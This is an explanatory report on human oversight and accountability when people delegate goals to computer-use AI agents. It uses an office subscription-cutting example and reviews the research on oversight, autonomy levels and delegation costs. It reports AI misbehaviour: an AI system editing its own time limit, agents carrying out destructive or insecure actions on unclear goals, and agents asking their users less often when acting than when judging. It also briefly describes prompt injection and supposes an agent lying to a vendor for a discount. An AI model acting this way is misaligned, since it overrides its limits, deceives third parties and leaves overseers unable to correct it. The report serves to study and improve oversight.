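# Human oversight and accountability when people delegate goals to AI agents that use software

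## How a stated goal becomes actions in software

An AI agent is an AI model that has access to tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, and chooses its own steps towards a goal. While a chatbot leaves the person to act on its answer, an agent can send the email, change the file or place the order itself. Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser. They are no longer only for specialists. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced in March that paying subscribers could let Claude, the company's AI model, operate their computers, and could send it tasks from a phone.

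People often give an AI agent a delegated goal, meaning an outcome without the steps. For example, an office manager might tell an agent to "cut our software subscriptions to under $2,000 a month" and give it access to work email, the company's credit card portal, and the administrator accounts for its subscription software. The agent then chooses the steps until it reports back, unless somebody has arranged otherwise.

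### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a cycle that every agent session follows. The model receives the goal and a list of the tools it may use. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for one action in software, such as running a command or clicking a button. A program around the model carries out each call and sends back the result, which the model uses to select its next step. The cycle repeats until the model replies without any tool calls, which the program treats as the end of the job.

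In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file of code. On the first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files on the second turn, then edits one of them and reruns the tests on the third. All three pass, and it reports success on the fourth. A harder job can take dozens of tool calls. For the office manager, the agent might search the email for receipts, then read the card statement, then open a design program's administrator page to see who has logged in lately. Each result affects what the agent does next, so there is no full list of actions for anyone to read beforehand.

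The model only requests actions, and the surrounding program performs them. A company can put a check between the two steps, such as a permission prompt, which stops the agent until the person allows or refuses the action. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal like any other result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Unless a developer caps the number of turns or the money spent, the agent runs until the model finishes, which can take a long time when the request is open-ended. In a long session, the record of the work can outgrow what the model can take in. The program then replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. An instruction typed at the start, such as "Leave the accounting package alone", could be lost this way. Anthropic recommends putting lasting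 rules in a file that the program supplies again with every request.

### Programming interfaces and screens

An agent can use software in two ways. The first is through a programming interface, a set of commands that one program offers to others. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that such a call names the operation and its details, so the service receiving it can check who is calling, reject a malformed request and keep a record.

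The second route is the graphical screen. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a cycle in which the program sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click at certain coordinates or text to type, and the program performs the action and sends a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for its own models. Both companies let the model return several actions in one batch. Anthropic cautions that a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn, so a program that requires human confirmation for risky steps has to request it before each action in the batch.

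An agent that controls the screen can use almost any program, including old ones with no programming interface. Its actions are also harder to check, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor at that moment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a small checkbox can have large consequences. They do not conclude that programming interfaces are simply safer. One command can do the work of many clicks, so a mistake in it does more damage. For example, a wrong command might remove every employee from an account when a stray click would have removed only one.

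According to Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries ready-made connections to a service, then the browser, then the screen. Fetching messages from the chat service Slack takes seconds through a connection but is much slower and more error-prone through the screen. Zhu and Cai warn that if a company puts its controls only on the first route, an agent can bypass them by falling back to another.

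The office manager's agent would probably use a connection for email and the browser or screen for the card portal and the smaller vendors' cancellation pages. Anthropic, one developer of such agents, strongly advises against using screen control to manage financial accounts, so even this ordinary office request would go against its advice.

### What the manager's sentence leaves out

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine such agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and then had a researcher play the part of an agent for 20 participants. They distinguish requests that name a gesture ("Click the back button") from requests that state an intent. They also list ways a request can be ambiguous, such as missing details and words that fit several things on the screen. The manager's sentence states an intent and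 gives almost no details besides the $2,000.

| Decision left open | Where it comes up when the manager does the work by hand |
|---|---|
| Which tools matter to the company | The administrator page, which may list users and their last logins |
| Whether data may be deleted | A warning on the cancellation page |
| Who must be asked first | The names of colleagues on the account, just before they lose access |
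| Whether to cancel, downgrade or bargain | The vendor's offer of a discount at the last step |
| Whether to accept a year's contract for a lower monthly price | The checkout page, with the total for the year |
| What counts as a software subscription, and whether $2,000 includes tax | Adding up the card statement, if the manager thinks of it |
| Whether a client contract requires the company to keep certain records | Probably nowhere |

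Someone working by hand encounters most of these decisions when a web page requires a choice, though even a careful person could miss the last two. The agent goes through the same pages, but it may make the choice itself without the manager learning that there was one.

Developers try to return some of these decisions to the user. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, changes account permissions, confirms a financial transaction or writes to somebody on the user's behalf. But it also lets the agent accept a website's "are you sure?" warning without asking again if the user's first request explicitly allowed this. Some cancellation pages mention the loss of data only in that warning. Whether the manager learns of the loss then depends on the agent recognising the click as a deletion.

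An agent can also mistake text in a page, file or message for an instruction from its user. Such text is called prompt injection. For example, a vendor's email in the manager's inbox might contain the line "renew now to avoid interruption", which the agent has to treat as information. Under OpenAI's rule, only direct instructions from the user count as permission.

### Who is involved, and who answers for what

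The manager is the user, who gives the agent its goal. The company is the deployer, which puts the agent to use. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent, and these may be two different firms. The card issuer and the software vendors own the services on which the agent acts. Other people are affected without having delegated anything, such as the designer who loses a program halfway through a project or the client whose files were in it. Zhu and Cai argue that these people need their own means of receiving notice, objecting and obtaining a remedy, since neither the user nor the agent represents them.

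Suppose that the agent cancels the design program and the vendor deletes the only copy of a client's files. Oversight, accountability and liability are separate matters here, though easily confused. Oversight is what people did before, during and after the work to keep the agent in line with what they wanted and could permit. Accountability means having to explain the outcome and face its consequences, and the manager's boss will presumably expect the manager to do so. Liability is a legal duty to bear the loss or pay for the harm, which could fall on the company, the vendor or somebody else, depending on the law and the contracts. Different people may be responsible for each. For example, if the IT department configured the agent, the manager may have to account for a result that they had little means of overseeing.

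### How people oversee agents in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how people actually oversee agents, whereas much of the writing on oversight concerns what people ought to do. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers found four kinds of oversight work.

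Some control over an agent is already in place before the developer types a request. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another left the default settings unchanged. Some developers had little say in these choices. For one of them, a different team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and split the job into small pieces, partly to make later review easier. The developers found it hard to know how much detail to give, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved.

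The developers rarely monitored the agent live, and most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked. They discussed reviewing its work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One developer read and approved every line of code. Others relied on shortcuts, such as taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had stuck to its plan.

The manager could do the equivalent of all four in the office by blocking the agent from the accounting package, asking for a list of proposed cancellations, watching the screen while the agent works, and comparing next month's card statement with the last one.

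The sample is small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the researchers recruited through professional contacts. They asked each developer what they did before, during and after the agent's work, and they acknowledge that these questions shaped the fourfold division, so it is only a convenient way to sort the work. Developers are also close to a best case because, as Zhu and Cai note, code is unusually easy to inspect. They point out that software records every change, tests catch some errors, and people can often undo a bad edit. The office manager has no equivalent tests for a cancelled subscription.

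The developers also delegated mostly small tasks. For production software, one developer put these at a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why so few developers watched the agents work.

### Why checking every step has become costly

Agents can now take on far longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly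 every 3.6 months.

AI progress is slower on tasks that have no automatic check. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which programs a company can do without looks more like that kind of work than like fixing code that fails a test.

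Screen control has improved quickly too. In the original study of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, the best agent completed under 12.2% of tasks and humans completed 72.4%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, and 75.7% on a stricter version that also scores intermediate steps. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports a score of 73% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 for Sai, an agent from Simular.

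These scores are high for a benchmark but rather low for an agent that uses a credit card. Suppose an agent gets the manager's subscriptions right nine times in ten, and the manager runs it every month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so somebody has to check the agent's work.

Checking every step an agent takes has drawbacks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that about 15% of those verdicts were wrong. In the real failures, bad planning and a failure to verify results outweighed misplaced clicks, so a person who watches the agent's clicks is monitoring the smaller source of failure.

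The other drawback is time. Dong describes tasks that run to hundreds of steps. Checking 300 steps at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes of unbroken attention, and ten seconds is hardly enough to decide whether a colleague still needs a program. At a minute each, checking takes five hours, and the manager could probably have cancelled the subscriptions by hand in that time.

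## What oversight must achieve to be meaningful

The office manager could click "Allow" on every permission prompt without overseeing the agent at all. Suppose that one prompt reads "Allow click on Confirm?" and the button closes the design program's account and deletes the client files in it. If the manager allows the click, the files are lost just as they would be if nobody had been asked. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, says that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself improve the outcome. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control.

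Three accounts of oversight offer stricter tests, which the manager can apply to the subscription job.

### Knowing enough and being able to act

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The primer, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In the office, the manager would need to know that the agent may accept a website's warning without asking again. Observation means seeing and understanding the agent's steps toward the result, such as its assumption that a program nobody has opened for 30 days is unused. The manager has control if they can restrict the agent's tools and data or forbid certain actions. Intervention is timely if the manager can stop or reverse a cancellation before the vendor deletes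 anything.

A limit gives little control if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Intervention depends on the other three components, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the agents Passi and Singh observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes to control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when it provides buttons without the conditions people need to use them well.

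Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. An overseer therefore needs "causal power", the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and "epistemic access", sufficient knowledge of the decision they face. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A button that halts the agent after the vendor has erased the files would be a pseudo-option for the manager. Abandoning the whole job would be a real option, even though it means losing an hour's work.

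The knowledge does not have to be perfect. The manager does not need to understand how the model works, as long as they know that this click will delete client files and that refusing it will keep them.

Power and knowledge may be connected in practice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. The experiment measured what people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, a manager whose answers make no difference has little reason to read the prompts.

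### Attention and motive

Sterz and colleagues add two conditions about the overseer's state of mind. The first is self-control, meaning that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A manager who has the powers and information to oversee an agent at step 10 of a task may no longer have the attention to use them by step 290.

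The other condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings, when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker. The office manager has a similar conflict if their boss judges them on the $2,000 target, because every program a colleague turns out to need makes the target harder to reach. Pressure to justify decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork.

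Passi and Singh ask employers to give overseers time and training, but their four components do not include motive or self-control. Their list is better for identifying missing information because it separates general knowledge of the agent from observation of the particular job. A manager may know how the agent usually behaves and still be unable to see what it is doing now.

According to Sterz and colleagues, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they summarise their position as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if he or she is effective enough for the context. Overseeing the downgrade of a $15 plan would require less effectiveness than overseeing the closure of an account that holds client files. They do not say how much is enough, which leaves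 a gap for anyone hoping to use their conditions to apply Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provision on human oversight.

### Control from a distance

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can control a system without being close to its actions in time or space. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant their account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

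Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Good results so far do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but was later found to be detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Finding such a fault requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different.

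Suppose the agent cancels six programs, and the company can do without all of them. If it chose them because nobody had logged in for 30 days, it was right by luck, and it would also have cancelled a program whose only user was on parental leave. Someone could test this by giving the agent a trial account that includes such a program.

Tracking also requires deciding whose reasons count. The manager wants a lower bill, the designer wants to finish a project, and the client wants the files kept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not give a general answer, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing a bad goal.

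People can make tracking easier by changing the surroundings instead of the system. The philosophers give the example of a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The manager could copy every client file to the company's own storage before the agent starts, so that no cancellation can destroy the only copy.

Tracing requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Their responsibility can date from before the harm, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Users therefore have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

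The accounts differ when the manager sets strict limits, starts the agent and goes to lunch. By Passi and Singh's test, the manager is not overseeing the agent effectively during that hour, because they see nothing and cannot step in. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as oversight, so for them much depends on whether the manager can undo a cancellation after lunch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could regard the agent as under control throughout, if it responds to the right reasons and the manager understood it before leaving. This last answer is the most convenient for a busy person but the hardest to verify, because it depends on how the agent would behave in situations that have not arisen.

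### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

These conditions concern whether a person is in a position to oversee, not how well they do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out signs of trouble from a stream of mostly ordinary events.

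A reviewer's performance on such a task has two measures. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and three reviewers answer the prompts.

| Reviewer | Actions approved | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
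| Approves everything | 100% | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% (0 of 980) | 98% |
| Reads carefully | 93.5% | 80% (16 of 20) | 5% (49 of 980) | 94.7% |
| Refuses at random | 93.5% | 5% (1 of 20) | 6.5% (64 of 980) | 91.7% |

Because 98% of the actions are safe, the reviewer who approves everything makes the most correct decisions but stops no harm. The careful reader and the random refuser have the same approval rate, although the careful reader stops 16 times as many harmful actions. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the actions, so a high approval rate could reflect either excellent judgement or no judgement.

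Of the 65 actions the careful reviewer refuses, 49 are safe, so about three in four refusals are unnecessary. A reviewer who notices this may start refusing fewer actions.

A reviewer can always catch more harmful actions by refusing more actions overall. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore distinguish sensitivity (how well people can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report them). The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The careful reader scores 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, while guessing scores about 0. If the same person became more suspicious but no more discerning, they might catch 95% of harmful actions and refuse 20% of safe ones, which also gives a d′ of about 2.5. They would stop three more harmful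 actions and refuse another 147 safe ones.

Neither rate reflects how bad each error is. A manager who stops 19 unwanted $15 renewals and misses the deletion of a client's files has a catch rate of 95%.

The company can't calculate the catch rate from an ordinary approval log, because nobody has marked which approved actions were harmful. It could estimate the rate by planting errors, such as a request to cancel the accounting package, which the program would never carry out even if the manager approved it. It would need to plant many, because if the manager caught 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. People may also look harder when errors turn up more often than they do in real work, which would make the estimate too high.

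### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

It would be much easier to ask the manager how carefully they checked, or to look at what they clicked, but these methods can give different answers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Looks Fine to Me*. Perceived oversight is a person's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work, which the researchers measure through ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight consists of observable steps to obtain or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements, running a test or questioning the agent. Effective oversight means the person found and resolved an error the researchers had planted.

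Even if the manager feels sure that the cancellations are right and the log shows that they opened four vendors' administrator pages, they could still let the deletion through if none of those pages listed the client files. Confidence is a particularly poor guide. In an experiment with programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants remained confident even when they missed the planted errors.

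How much a person types can also be a misleading sign of how closely they are overseeing an agent. One person told the researchers that a long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Someone who types nothing for two minutes may be reading closely.

Sterz and colleagues call a person "effective" if they are in a position to reduce the risk, while Dissanayake and colleagues use the word for someone who has actually dealt with the error. A manager can be well placed and still miss a deletion, or be badly placed and stop one by luck. If the agent makes no mistakes, the result alone cannot show whether anyone was paying attention.

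### Whether anyone can meet these tests

One objection is that no user could meet such conditions for every action. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents display their processing in a form that suits the agent, when an overseer needs something a person can understand and stay focused on. Better displays would help, but Gaube and colleagues note that people are badly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

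The objection holds if the manager must meet the conditions for every action, but it has less force if the manager needs to meet them only where the stakes require it. Of the 300 steps, perhaps a dozen are cancellations, and the rest are searches, scrolling and page loads. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect people other than the user. Somebody still has to identify those actions in advance, and a harmful click that looks like routine navigation would go unreviewed.

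Other people and safeguards can take on part of the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. In the office, the manager would review each cancellation, the IT department would look for patterns in the agent's mistakes across several months, and a compliance officer would check that client contracts allow the files to be sent. A spending limit on the card would apply even when nobody was monitoring the agent.

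How much additional checks help depends on how independent they are. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of harmful actions would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, because both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If both rely on the agent's own summary, they will tend to miss the same things, and the second reviewer will add much less. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also explain and validate its own work.

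A company may struggle to find out which safeguards an agent has. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and technical documentation. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent reaches its tools, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only six made clear where a person or policy could stop the agent, four whether the check on its work was independent, two how to recover from an error, and one how an affected person could challenge an action. Agents may have controls that the documents don't mention, so these counts do not show how well products are protected. But the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical buyer might find even less.

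A more serious difficulty is that sharing a duty among several people may leave no one responsible for it. In a hiring case that Gaube and colleagues worked through on paper, having two formally designated overseers created a risk of diffused responsibility, since each could leave the job to the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a worse arrangement, in which nobody meets the tracing condition. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do.

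The same could easily happen in the office. The IT department knows that the agent sometimes accepts deletion warnings without asking, but considers subscriptions the manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility but believes the agent always asks. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, but each must have the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, so one person's knowledge cannot be combined with another's power. They do not address group responsibility.

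The company can therefore divide up the checking, but for each serious harm it needs at least one person who understands the danger, can stop it and knows that this is their job. Passi and Singh ask organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or contest its output, and to count this as part of that person's work. For the design program, the company could give this job to the head of design, explain to them how the agent handles deletion warnings, and give them a day's notice of any cancellation and the right to refuse it.

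## Deciding what to hand over and setting its limits

The company has to give the head of design that right before the agent starts. The manager must also decide by then whether to delegate the job, how much freedom to give the agent, how to word the goal, and what the agent can access. The manager has time to think these choices through because no half-finished task is on hold until they decide.

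### When delegation pays

An agent that does a two-hour job in ten minutes does not save the manager two hours. The manager has to write the instructions and check the work, and some errors will get past the check. Delegation pays when:

time to do the task oneself > time to specify it + time to check it + expected loss from missed errors

The expected loss is the chance of a serious error, times the share of such errors that the check misses, times the size of the loss. An error counts as caught only if someone finds it in time to prevent or undo the harm.

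In one part of the subscription job, the agent downgrades unused paid plans to free ones, which the manager can reverse with a click. In another, it closes accounts, and the vendors then delete the files in them. All the figures are illustrative, and losses are converted into working time.

| | Downgrading plans (reversible) | Closing accounts (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it by hand | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
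| Specifying the task | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking the work | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of a serious error | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Loss if the check misses it | 1 hour | 200 hours |
| Expected loss | 1.2 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Total cost of delegating | 31.2 minutes | 270 minutes |

Delegating the downgrades saves about an hour and a half. Delegating the closures takes, on average, two and a half hours more than doing them by hand, although the agent is equally reliable and the manager checks equally well. The manager might not notice for years, because they would save 90 minutes on each of 49 jobs out of 50 and lose 200 hours of work on the other.

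Better checking could make up the difference, but it would have to catch 92.5% of errors in the same 20 minutes. Copying the files first is easier. If that takes 30 minutes and cuts the possible loss to one hour, delegating the closures takes about 61 minutes in all.

The rule is a little biased against using the agent because it leaves out people's mistakes. If the manager would destroy the files once in every 100 attempts by hand, that risk adds 120 minutes to the total for doing the task by hand, and the two totals become fairly close, at 240 and 270 minutes.

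In practice the manager won't know the chance of an error, but they can work out how low it would have to be. Delegating the closures saves 90 minutes per job before any losses, which is 0.75% of the 200 hours lost to a serious error, so delegation saves time overall only if such an error gets through less than once in about 133 jobs. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the manager would need to see about 400 jobs in a row without a missed error, which would take 33 years at one job a month.

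Whether people can undo an agent's action may depend on how and where the agent carries it out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could reasonably move a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, but permanently deleting it would remove that chance to recover it. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) notes that people can undo a deletion from storage only if the storage keeps old versions.

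When an agent's work is easy to check, the check takes less time and catches more mistakes. The manager can quickly compare a list of subscriptions with the card statement. But finding out whether a colleague still needs a program may mean asking them, which the manager would also have to do without the agent.

The size of the loss should include harm to other people, such as a client whose files disappear, even if the company never has to pay for it. An average is a poor guide when the loss could ruin the company or would fall on someone who never agreed to the risk. In those cases the manager should not delegate the irreversible step to the agent, even if the calculation favours delegating it.

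### How much freedom to give the agent

Delegation can be partial. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. They name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

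| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the subscription job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The manager goes through the accounts and has the agent summarise a contract |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time | The agent adds up receipts while the manager asks colleagues what they use |
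| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks which programs matter, then works out the cancellations |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | The agent chooses the cancellations and asks for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent cancels what it chooses, and the manager reads about it |

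The difference between a consultant and an approver is easy to miss. In an example by Feng and colleagues, an agent is writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, where the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm. The manager would be asked "Which of these programs would your team miss?" at level 3 and "Cancel these six?" at level 4, and only the first question is likely to make them think of the designer.

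Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 to tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it is easier to justify in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or where human intervention would make the result worse.

The levels describe how an agent is meant to work with its user, but actual use may differ. An approver who says yes to everything is close to being an observer, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem of level 4. The level may also change over time, since users often give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it.

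Some organisations may still find the levels useful for setting rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for their own use, adopts them and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. The manager can also use different levels within one job. They might observe while the agent collects receipts, act as a consultant while it compares programs, and take over as operator to close an account.

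### Wording the goal

The more freedom an agent has, the more it matters what it does when the goal is unclear or unwise. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Just Do It!?* with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on a realistic desktop. In 30 tasks, a harmless-sounding request becomes harmful in context. Another 30 leave out something important, and the last 30 contain a contradiction or ask for something impossible.

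An agent asked to share agenda notes with colleagues sent the whole document, including private notes. Agents asked to run "a script" that tidies a folder found two, often chose one by its name without reading it, and deleted every file. Some agents asked to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk resorted to system commands that left the test machine unable to start.

The nine models showed an intention to pursue such goals anyway in an average of 80.8% of tasks, ranging from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They fully carried out the unwanted actions in 41.3% of tasks. Some of the gap between intention and completion reflects a lack of ability, since the smallest models showed the intention about as often as the others but frequently failed to complete the actions.

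The study is evidence of how agents fail, but the manager cannot use these rates to estimate how often an ordinary office job will go wrong. The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour.

Telling the agents to be careful helped only somewhat. An instruction to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and other context reduced the average from 80.8% to 65.2%, and an instruction to pause and reflect before every step reduced it to 61.4%. The benefit varied greatly by model. The second instruction reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1%. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to some confidential files was insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one.

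Newer models have similar problems on a related test. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions but danger in the surroundings or the result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in about 48%. The test is severe because it counts a task as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm, and many tasks involve phishing pages or deceptive pop-ups, so its rates are not comparable with those from BLIND-ACT. Ding and colleagues also found that the models' safety training rarely took effect after the first few steps, which is worrying for a job of 300 steps.

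Pochampally's study, from October 2026, covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were given 156 short scenarios and asked whether the agent should act or check with the user first. Many of the scenarios were in pairs that differed in one respect. All ten models were far less willing to act when the user had not requested the action. They were also 17 to 63 percentage points less willing when the action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The manager should therefore not count on an agent to pause because colleagues will be affected.

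Every model asked the user less often when it did the task with simulated tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and in 4.2% when doing the task. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but an agent that gives sensible answers about when it would ask may still not ask when it acts.

Written rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that specified whether to act or ask, and they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Under ordinary written policies, their few errors were all unnecessary questions. The test cases were clean and artificial, and a real office will produce some cases that no rule covers. Still, "ask before closing any account" is likely to work better than "be careful", because the agent has less to judge.

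The manager could replace the original sentence with something like this:

"List every software subscription on the company card and who uses it. Propose changes that would bring the total under $2,000 a month before tax. Do not cancel anything, close any account or delete any data. If you cannot tell whether someone needs a program, put it on a separate list. If we cannot reach $2,000 without losing programs people use, tell me how close we can get."

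The last two sentences give the agent an acceptable way to report doubt or failure, which the original goal did not. The new version takes perhaps five minutes longer to write, and the break-even calculation should include that time. It also settles several choices that the original left open, although the manager still has to know enough to think of them.

### Vague goals and cheating

A vague goal can also change how the person giving it behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls, paying them one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, using one of three methods:

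| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, whether or not people had a choice about delegating. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine, so they do not have to write an instruction they know is dishonest, such as "if the die shows one, report six".

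The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect. Only the setting at one end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch away from it counted as a partial cheat. But the researchers also compared the size of the reported rolls, and their main findings held.

The manager types an instruction instead of turning a dial, and the evidence on typed instructions is more reassuring. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% said they had asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. But ordinary language can be as vague as a dial. For example, "get it under $2,000" sets a target without saying which methods are acceptable.

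Suppose a vendor offers charities half price, and the agent falsely ticks the charity box. The manager would probably never have lied to the vendor personally, but might not ask how the agent got the discount.

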